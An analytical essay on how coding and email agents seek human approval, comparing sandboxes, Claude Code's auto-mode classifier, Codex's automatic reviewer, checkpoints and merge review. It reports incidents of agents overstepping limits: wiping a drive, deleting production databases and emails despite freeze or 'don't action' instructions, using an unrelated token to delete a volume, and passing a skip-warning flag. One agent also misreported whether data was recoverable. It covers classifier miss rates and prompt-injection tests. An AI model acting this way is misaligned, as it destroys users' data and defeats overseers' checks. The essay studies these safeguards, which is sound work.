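OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, partly uses the same kind of rules as coding agents. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on the real computer only if the general policy, an allowlist and, where required, the user's approval all permit it. When two settings conflict, the stricter one applies. If an owner sets a machine to ask every time, a looser setting for one session will not override that. But a setting called "full" skips the approvals altogether, and owners have a strong reason to use it because the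 agent is supposed to work while they sleep.

These approvals cover commands, and a separate policy controls which other tools the agent may use. For an assistant that handles mail, the difficult decision is often whether to send a particular message to a particular person, and an allowlist of commands cannot be used to make that decision.

When ChatGPT works through a connected app, such as an email account, users can choose which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. The approval prompt may also offer an "Always allow" button, much like the one in coding agents. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of company-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. The account-wide setting does not include "Allow all actions", so users generally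 have to grant that permission to one app or account at a time.

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. It wrote a separate confirmation policy for them because they act on their own initiative. Early testing found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI revised the policy and reports that the revision fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, including those where the user had told a dot never to ask permission.

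It also tested whether dots notice when their authority changes partway through a task, such as when a permission is revoked or the job is narrowed. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was explicit.

The agents did worse when tasks followed one another and the boundaries shifted without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with seven consecutive tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the rate for twelve tasks would be about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as work accumulates, although the difference could be due to chance. None of the violations was severe. Typical ones were carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, or editing a shared document without being asked. A confirmation policy aimed at payments and deletions would probably miss such actions, because each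 one looks too minor to justify an interruption.

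## What takes the place of the person's approval

Four mechanisms now serve much of the purpose of approval prompts in coding agents. A sandbox limits what a command can reach. A permission classifier is a model that allows or blocks actions. Checkpoints let the user undo edits, and in merge review, people check a finished change before it joins the shared code. Both come too late to stop a harmful command, but they let people judge a result instead of predicting it from one line of text.

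### Sandboxes

The operating system enforces limits on a sandboxed command and any program it starts. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can read most files but can write only to the project folder and a few other permitted places, and it has no network access until someone approves an address. A person who adds `npm test` to an allowlist approves whatever the tests do, but the sandbox still limits them, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

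The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Anthropic built the sandbox because approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The developer in the earlier example would see 16 prompts a day instead of 100, and could read them all in 4 minutes instead of 25. If every harmful command still triggered a prompt, about one prompt in 80 would be harmful instead of one in 500. Harmful prompts would still be rare, but it would be somewhat easier to stay alert for them.

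The 84% figure measures interruptions, not safety, since a sandbox with very loose limits would also produce few prompts. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the project's code. Even a short list of approved addresses can allow too much. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, files left Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, through an address the product needed to function. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permitting everything a program can do there.

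Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing and web tools follow permission rules instead. If a required sandbox component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands outside the sandbox, although administrators can prevent the program from starting in that case. Codex turns its sandbox on and network access off by default. OpenAI's policy for its own employees' use of Codex allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 most often deleted files unexpectedly when users had given Codex full access without these protections (quoted in Willison, 2026).

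In the invoice repair, a sandbox would confine the tests and the date library's installation scripts. It would not check whether the project needs a date library or leave a record of anyone taking responsibility. A sandbox can also make an agent's work harder to see. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This isolation contained the agent but also blocked companies' monitoring software, and their security teams asked why. Administrators can retrieve logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

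### Claude Code's auto mode

Some useful actions, such as the push that delivers the invoice fix, have to cross the sandbox boundary. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow them.

Claude Code runs most file reads and edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier, and does the same with commands that match the user's narrower allow rules. The classifier reviews most other shell commands, along with web requests, calls to external tools and edits outside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If that first answer is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.

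The classifier's input includes the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. Anthropic accepts that this hides some useful context. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A separate check scans tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent about them.

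The classifier has to decide what the user authorized as well as what the command does. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can lapse if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

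When the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run, where there may be no user to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point, but according to the current documentation it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one refusal.

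Anthropic has since added many rules, including several on sharing sensitive data, but it has also relaxed at least one. At launch, the default rules blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. They now allow a push to any branch of the current repository, including main, unless the content or the branch's purpose raises a separate concern. The invoice fix could therefore reach the team's main branch without anyone looking at it, unless the server requires a review.

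Auto mode would probably also let the agent install the unnecessary date library, since the classifier checks for danger and overreach, not poor design. Because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, users get fewer chances to correct a mistaken plan. They can open a list of recently blocked actions, but nothing draws their attention to the approved ones.

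### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published results from three tests when it explained how auto mode worked. In the table, an overreaching action is one that goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
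| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff, which may be sensible because people could go back to the mode with no checks if the tool blocked one ordinary action in twelve.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that were discovered later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the branch's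 history.

An independent test found a much higher miss rate. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove old files. The requests varied in how clearly they identified their target, how much they could affect and how risky they were. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%. Some overreaching actions never went to the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of those that did. Auto mode also blocked about 20% of the acceptable actions. A Claude model judged which actions were acceptable, and people verified its judgments.

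The two miss rates differ so much largely because the tests were different. AmPermBench deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from real work. The result suggests that auto mode is weakest when a request is vague. In these cases, a user who reads the prompt has an advantage because they know which branches they meant.

Both tests used an older model as the classifier, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since launch. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to add synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

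Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The data come from real use, but a model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

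### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a request to control a desktop application still goes to the user.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent. It receives more context than Anthropic's classifier, including the main agent's visible messages and the results of relevant tool calls, but not the main agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. The extra context can show where a detail came from, but it may also contain hostile text. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach.

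After a refusal, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too. It treats the user's approval as evidence and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In the sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, the reviewer received 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. It approved 713 of them. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

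A person who approved 99% of requests would seem to be approving them without scrutiny, and the approval rate can't show whether a model reviews them more carefully. Tests using actions known to be dangerous are more informative. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of cases where hostile instructions led to attempts to run an attacker's code or send data out. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though they consider most of the added misses too minor to block. They give no sample sizes. They also caution that testers sometimes misled the reviewer, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox.

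Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with its reviewer against hostile instructions in material the agents read. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Code, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex. Most of that difference comes from the underlying models. With the checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while the Codex reviewer reduced them by more than two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

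### Comparing a classifier with a person

In one direct comparison, Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 planted commands it had used to test people. The people refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the people had caught only six, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

Nobody has measured a consistently attentive person in the same way, so the table uses the earlier worked example's assumption that a careful reader would miss 10% of harmful commands. It applies that rate and the published miss rates to the 50 harmful commands that the developer in the example faces each year.

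| Reviewer | Basis for the rate | Missed | Missed in a year, of 50 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Careful reader | assumption | 10% | 5 |
| Codex's reviewer | synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | about 5 |
| Auto mode | planted commands | 11% | 5 or 6 |
| Auto mode | real overreaching actions | 17% | 8 or 9 |
| Auto mode | ambiguous requests in AmPermBench | 81% | 40 or 41 |
| Average paid tester | planted commands | 86.4% | 43 |
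| Tester after 50 or more prompts | planted commands | about 95% | 47 or 48 |

Auto mode is probably a large improvement for someone who approves prompts without reading them. At the 17% rate, a careful reader who switched to it would let through three or four more harmful commands a year and save 104 hours of reading. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

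The comparison is rough because the tests contain different kinds of danger. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a model could recognize them from the text alone. Judging whether an action overreaches requires knowing what the user wanted, which the model has to infer. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake.

The miss rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the agent attempts. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more work, and people may give it riskier tasks. It would have to attempt about five times as many harmful actions to cancel out a drop in the miss rate from 86.4% to 17%. Having one model review everyone's actions may also concentrate errors, because a weakness in that model affects all its users at once, while different people tend to overlook different things.

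### Checkpoints

Checkpoints, such as the copies that Claude Code saves before it edits a file, make a mistaken edit easy to correct, but they don't prevent any action.

According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, checkpointing tracks only changes that an agent makes with its file-editing tools. Restoring a checkpoint would bring back `invoice.js`, but it would not undo the change `npm install luxon` made to the project's list of dependencies, because that change came from a shell command. Git could restore the list if the developer had committed it.

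This limit matters in Claude Code's accept-edits mode, which also approves some shell commands in advance, including the file-deletion command `rm`. A user who chose the mode because edits are easy to undo could lose a project file that neither git nor a checkpoint had saved.

AWS describes similar limits for its coding agent, Kiro, whose checkpoints last for one session and do not cover files outside the working directory. Users can list and compare the checkpoints, which helps them follow what the agent has done. But someone still has to notice a mistake in time, and a checkpoint doesn't show who accepted the change.

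### Review before merging

Developers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which others can examine before merging it into the main code. This merge review is better suited to correcting a poor approach than the other substitutes. Someone reviewing the invoice fix can see that the agent added a whole library to correct a date by one day, and ask for something simpler. The review also keeps the team informed and records who approved the change. It does not prevent harm the agent does while working, some of which leaves no trace in the code.

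Agents do not always require this review. Farrag and Saber found no documented merge gate for Claude Code outside auto mode. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull requests or merging any that no human has approved, but the classifier sometimes makes mistakes. Devin asks for approval before a hosted deployment, except in enterprise organizations. A team can get a firmer guarantee by requiring review on the server that hosts its code, where the rule applies whatever mode the agent is in.

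Faster agents also give reviewers more to read. Anthropic found that users of auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. If a team spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes, reviewing 25% more in the same ten hours would cut the time for each from 30 minutes to 24. At Nuro, which also uses auto mode, agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for people to review by morning. These examples don't show how closely anyone reads the changes.

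Limited evidence suggests that fatigue can recur at this stage. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* come from this kind of review, though the code may also have improved. Here too, researchers could run a stronger test by planting defects and comparing how many reviewers catch in light and heavy weeks. Reviewers do have some advantages over people answering prompts, because they make fewer decisions and see the whole change. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which is a hopeful sign that people pay more attention to larger decisions.

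Models review finished code as well. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer examines every pull request. OpenAI tuned it to raise fewer false alarms even though it would miss somewhat more faults, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. A human reviewer is then most needed for faults the tool did not report. In a similar task, in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to fix most of the defects that had passed automatic checks.

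## What failures show about approval

Merge review comes after the agent has finished, but the worst accidents have happened while agents were working, usually because an agent deleted something that was never part of a pull request. An approval prompt can stop such a deletion only if it appears in time, it shows what would be lost, and someone reads it. Attackers have also exploited permissive settings, but nobody intended harm in the accidents described here.

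### No prompt appeared

In late 2025, a Greek designer called Tassos was building an app in Google's Antigravity editor. Windows Central reports that the app's server needed a restart and that its cache of temporary files had to be cleared first. Tassos asked the agent to clear it. According to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, the agent's command erased the entire D: drive.

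Antigravity was in Turbo mode, which runs terminal commands without approval, so Tassos saw only the result. He could not recover the deleted files, but he had most of them on another drive. He posted the agent's messages and an 11-minute video of the damage, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Google was investigating. In a report kept by the public AI Incident Database, Tassos accepts part of the blame for trusting the tool and assigns the rest to a design with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

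Tassos had chosen to work without prompts, but the Cursor user whose mode kept reverting to Auto-review believed that prompts were on. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the user reports first noticing the problem on June 30, when the editor started running commands without approval and one of them deleted a database.

A reply from Cursor in *Run mode not respected* suggests a possible reason, the pre-checked "Enable Auto-review" box on approval prompts, which it confirms is "an intentional nudge". If that box caused the change, approving one harmless command removed the prompt for the harmful one.

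### A deletion the person agreed to

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and machine learning. He also teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the real databases and servers it manages.

On February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the infrastructure behind his course platform. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describe what happened:

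1. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. He refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and planned to build everything again.
3. Claude Code was in the mode that skips permissions. It began creating duplicates while Grigorev was still wondering why the plan listed about a hundred items instead of five or six. He stopped it.
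4. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive.
5. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice. Terraform's record now described the live course platform.
6. Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that made sense.

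The command deleted the platform's automatic backups and its database, which held two and a half years of homework and project submissions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a quick answer, he had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Claude Code showed no approval prompt, but Grigorev had read its proposal to run `terraform destroy`. In the post-mortem he says he didn't stop the agent, and in the interview he remembers agreeing with it. An approval prompt would have repeated a question he had already answered.

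Terraform's own confirmation prompt might have saved the database. Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy, which here would have included the production database, and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve command", and Terraform's automatic approval skips that confirmation.

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, for the accident. Immediately afterward, he began reviewing each Terraform plan and running the commands himself, which is stricter than per-action approval.

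### Instructions mistaken for limits

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

The agent kept changing code anyway. On the ninth day, after some database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had not realized that the app used one database for both development and live data.

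Lemkin's freeze was a message to the model, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. SaaStr says enforcing a freeze on the platform was "simply impossible".

Lemkin also relied on the agent to assess the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

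AI experts can make the same mistake. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted by TechBriefly (2026), ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had gained her trust. It then deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox.

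With a larger inbox to process, OpenClaw may have shortened the conversation and dropped her instruction. A rule enforced by the program avoids this risk.

Yue was on the loop in the sense that she could watch the agent, but she could not stop it from her phone. A screenshot that Willison describes shows the commands appearing in her chat, including one labeled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". She asked the agent what it was doing, and had to run to the computer where it was installed to stop it. The loss was probably temporary, because Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

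### Access that nobody meant to give

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

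To do so, it took an access token from an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database. Within nine seconds, the database and its backups were gone, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

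Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered all the data.

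Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind. But deletion requests sent by a program took effect at once, and the agent sent its request that way. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests.

Crane doesn't mention which of Cursor's approval modes was on. Someone may have approved the request, an old exemption may have covered it, or there may have been no approval prompt at all. The token would have been just as dangerous in each case.

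An Amazon outage also involved an agent with excessive access, the only point on which the conflicting accounts agree. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, describes a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but in this case the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

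Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same access could have done the same damage. The access made the deletion possible, but by the newspaper's account the agent chose to do it. Amazon has an interest in blaming the configuration because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

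An Amazon spokesperson also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Either an engineer approved the deletion, or the default was off and the engineer's broad permissions allowed Kiro to proceed without approval.

### What a prompt would have shown

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a real project in 103 seconds, despite instructions to modify only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the computer. A command to delete a test copy can therefore also delete real files whose location doesn't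 appear in the command.

For each accident, the table compares what an approval prompt would probably have shown with what the person needed to know. The wording of some commands is a guess based on the published accounts.

| Accident | Likely text of the prompt | What the person needed to know |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Antigravity | a deletion on the D: drive | the command covers the whole drive |
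| DataTalks.Club | `terraform destroy` | the state file describes the live platform |
| Replit | a command that removes database records | the development database is also the live one |
| OpenClaw | a command to trash all older mail not on a list | nothing more |
| PocketOS | a web request with `volumeDelete` and an ID | the ID belongs to the production volume |
| Kiro | the deletion of an environment | customers are using it |
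| Claude Code, September 2026 | a deletion in the test copy | the copy contains junctions to real files |

Yue would almost certainly have refused, since she objected as soon as she saw the commands. Lemkin probably would have too. Any request to change data during a freeze was wrong, so he didn't need to know which database the command affected. In the PocketOS case, a request to delete a volume should have surprised anyone who thought the agent was fixing a login problem, even if they couldn't tell which volume.

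Tassos had chosen a mode without prompts. A prompt might have saved his drive, but only if he had read it closely, because he was expecting a deletion and the path to a folder can differ from the path to a drive by only a few characters. Like most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, he might well have approved the command.

Approval prompts would have helped Grigorev and the owner of the 48,000 files least. In both cases, the command matched what the person wanted, and the danger came from a state file or a junction that the command did not show, so someone who read the command carefully could still have approved it.

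Watching the agent would not have made up for this. Claude Code was deleting about 466 files a second, so a developer who took five seconds to understand the display and press Escape would have lost more than 2,300 files.

A prompt also fails if the agent can answer it. Prisma, which makes database software, long relied on a warning that all data would be lost, and says users were "one `y` away from disaster". When its tool runs without a person present, the warning stops the command, but the error message names the option that skips the warning, and agents then use it. In one case, an agent asked to change a single field deleted 87 tables because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

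Crane wants services like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. That would have protected PocketOS regardless of Cursor's settings, but only if the message identified the volume as production. Railway's 48-hour delay requires less of the person, who only has to notice the loss afterward, as Crane did, contacting Railway within ten minutes.

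Most of the recoveries depended on copies the agent had not destroyed. Tassos had another drive, AWS had a hidden copy of Grigorev's database, and Railway recovered PocketOS's database. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

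### What accident reports cannot show

Lemkin warned an agent eleven times, and it still ignored his instruction. A few cases like this prove that such failures can happen, but not how often they do or whether agents are more dangerous without approval prompts than with them.

The best-documented accidents come from people who were used to writing for an audience. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane are all founders, and Yue posted about her inbox on X. A bank employee who approves a bad command is unlikely to publish an account of it. People may also be quicker to report that a tool acted without asking than to admit they clicked yes, so public accounts probably understate how often someone approved the harmful action.

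There is little evidence for some dramatic losses. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reports that an Antigravity agent wiped a laptop's C: drive in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Neither account establishes the cause as well as Grigorev's does.

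The agents' own explanations are weak evidence too. Replit's agent said it had panicked, and Crane's agent listed the safety rules it had broken. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) quotes Claude blaming its "own carelessness". Models write such explanations when upset users ask for them, and the explanations can be plausible but inaccurate. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered, which was much easier to check.

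Larger collections of incidents still don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody publishes the total number of agent runs. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million runs, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

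Comparing approval settings also requires knowing how often each is used across all runs, and that information is missing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, about 28% of the reports involved a user who had approved actions automatically. If 28% of all comparable runs used automatic approval, the reports would be no evidence that it added risk. If only 5% did, automatic approval would be associated with about seven times the risk, though people might also choose it for riskier work. Both calculations assume that none of the other reports involved automatic approval.

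Harms that approval prompts prevented are even harder to count. When a developer refuses to let an agent delete a database, there is rarely anything to report. Agent makers could count refused commands and compare the counts across settings, but someone would still have to judge which commands would have caused harm.

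## How each step was justified by the one before

Nobody knows how often agents cause harm under each approval setting, so makers have mostly defended a new setting by comparing it with what people were already doing. Each comparison can be sound, and the series can still end in an arrangement that few people would have accepted at the start. The law article *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that an action in law, ethics or public policy usually needs a justification, so a slippery slope in those fields is first of all a series of arguments. But people can also take the next step without any argument, or refuse it despite a good one, so whether the reasoning is sound is a separate question from whether one step made the next more likely.

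### The consistency argument

No maker has published the argument in full, but it would run roughly like this:

1. The level of permission that people use now is acceptable.
2. The next level adds only a little risk.
3. Anyone who accepts one level should accept another that is only slightly riskier.
4. So the next level is acceptable too.
5. The same reasoning applies again at every level, up to a fully permissive mode.

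Justifying each step by the one before has the form of an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle, but a company deciding on permissions can avoid it by setting a limit on risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will tolerate a 3% chance per year of losing production data to an agent. Its present setting carries a 1% chance, and each loosening adds half a percentage point. The fourth loosening brings the risk to the limit, the fifth exceeds it, and the tenth brings it to 6%. Someone who compares each setting only with the previous one sees the same reassuringly small increase all ten times. From the fifth step on, consistency with earlier decisions no longer justifies loosening further, but the company will notice only if it compares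 the total risk with the 3% limit each time.

The example also assumes that the risks are additive, but often they aren't. In the invoice repair, exempting edits from approval and exempting tests each seemed minor, but together they let the agent run code that nobody had reviewed.

The steps between modes differ greatly in risk, although a menu makes them look even. When an agent edits `invoice.js` without asking, the worst likely result is a bad edit that git can reverse. When it can run any command on a laptop with live cloud credentials, it can delete the company's database. A developer can allow the edits and forbid the commands without being inconsistent. Anthropic makes much the same distinction in auto mode, where edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them in version control.

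The weakest premise is that the present level is acceptable. A setting can be popular for a long time without being safe, because the people who put up with it may never have considered the risk. Anthropic reported that about half of active command-line users had exempted some shell command from approval, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Yet Anthropic evidently thinks many of those exemptions were a mistake, because auto mode suspends the ones broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

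### Arguing from a bad baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly avoided that premise by arguing nearly the opposite, that people's present habits are dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues argued that frequent prompts had pushed Codex users into riskier habits, and offered a model reviewer as the safer choice. This argument is better than the one from consistency, because someone who has switched off every check does gain from a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions.

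The strength of this argument depends on whom the reviewer replaces, and Anthropic's answer changed within five months. In March 2026, Anthropic still called asking before every command and file change "a safe default". It said auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It also wrote that whether a 17% miss rate was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts" and made auto mode the default for careful and careless users alike, except those who had pinned a different default.

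New evidence supported the change, since Anthropic's paid testers had by then refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. But that makes the average user a very low standard, which a classifier that caught 14% would have met. Auto mode caught 89%, so the case for it doesn't depend on the standard being low, though someone could later use the same standard to defend a much weaker check.

The companies that make agents also help set the baseline against which replacements for human approval are judged. When a tool shows people hundreds of one-line commands, they learn to approve them carelessly, which lowers the standard a replacement has to beat. Anthropic's August tests compared auto mode with the existing prompts. More informative prompts might have done better and would have made a fairer comparison.

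### How one decision makes another likelier

One decision can make another more likely without justifying it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Being able to draw a sensible line between A and B helps little unless the people who decide later will draw it there. The paper is about legislatures and courts, but approval settings also result from a series of decisions by people who want different things, in this case makers, administrators and users.

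The simplest mechanism is that the first step makes the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a city voting on street cameras. A fifth of voters want none, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent storage, and the rest want the full system. But 30% of those who want cameras of either kind object to the price. Cameras alone win 56% of the vote, while the full system would have won only 42%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the price objection disappears and the full system wins 60%. The voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least, though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

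GitHub has made a similar step possible in code review. Copilot already commented on pull requests when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every review would also assess whether the change was ready to approve. Administrators can now let Copilot give the approval itself. This is off by default, but because Copilot already reads the changes, a company only has to change a setting. Letting Copilot approve changes would also weaken a check that made looser permissions easier to accept, since people could tell themselves that somebody would read the code before merging it.

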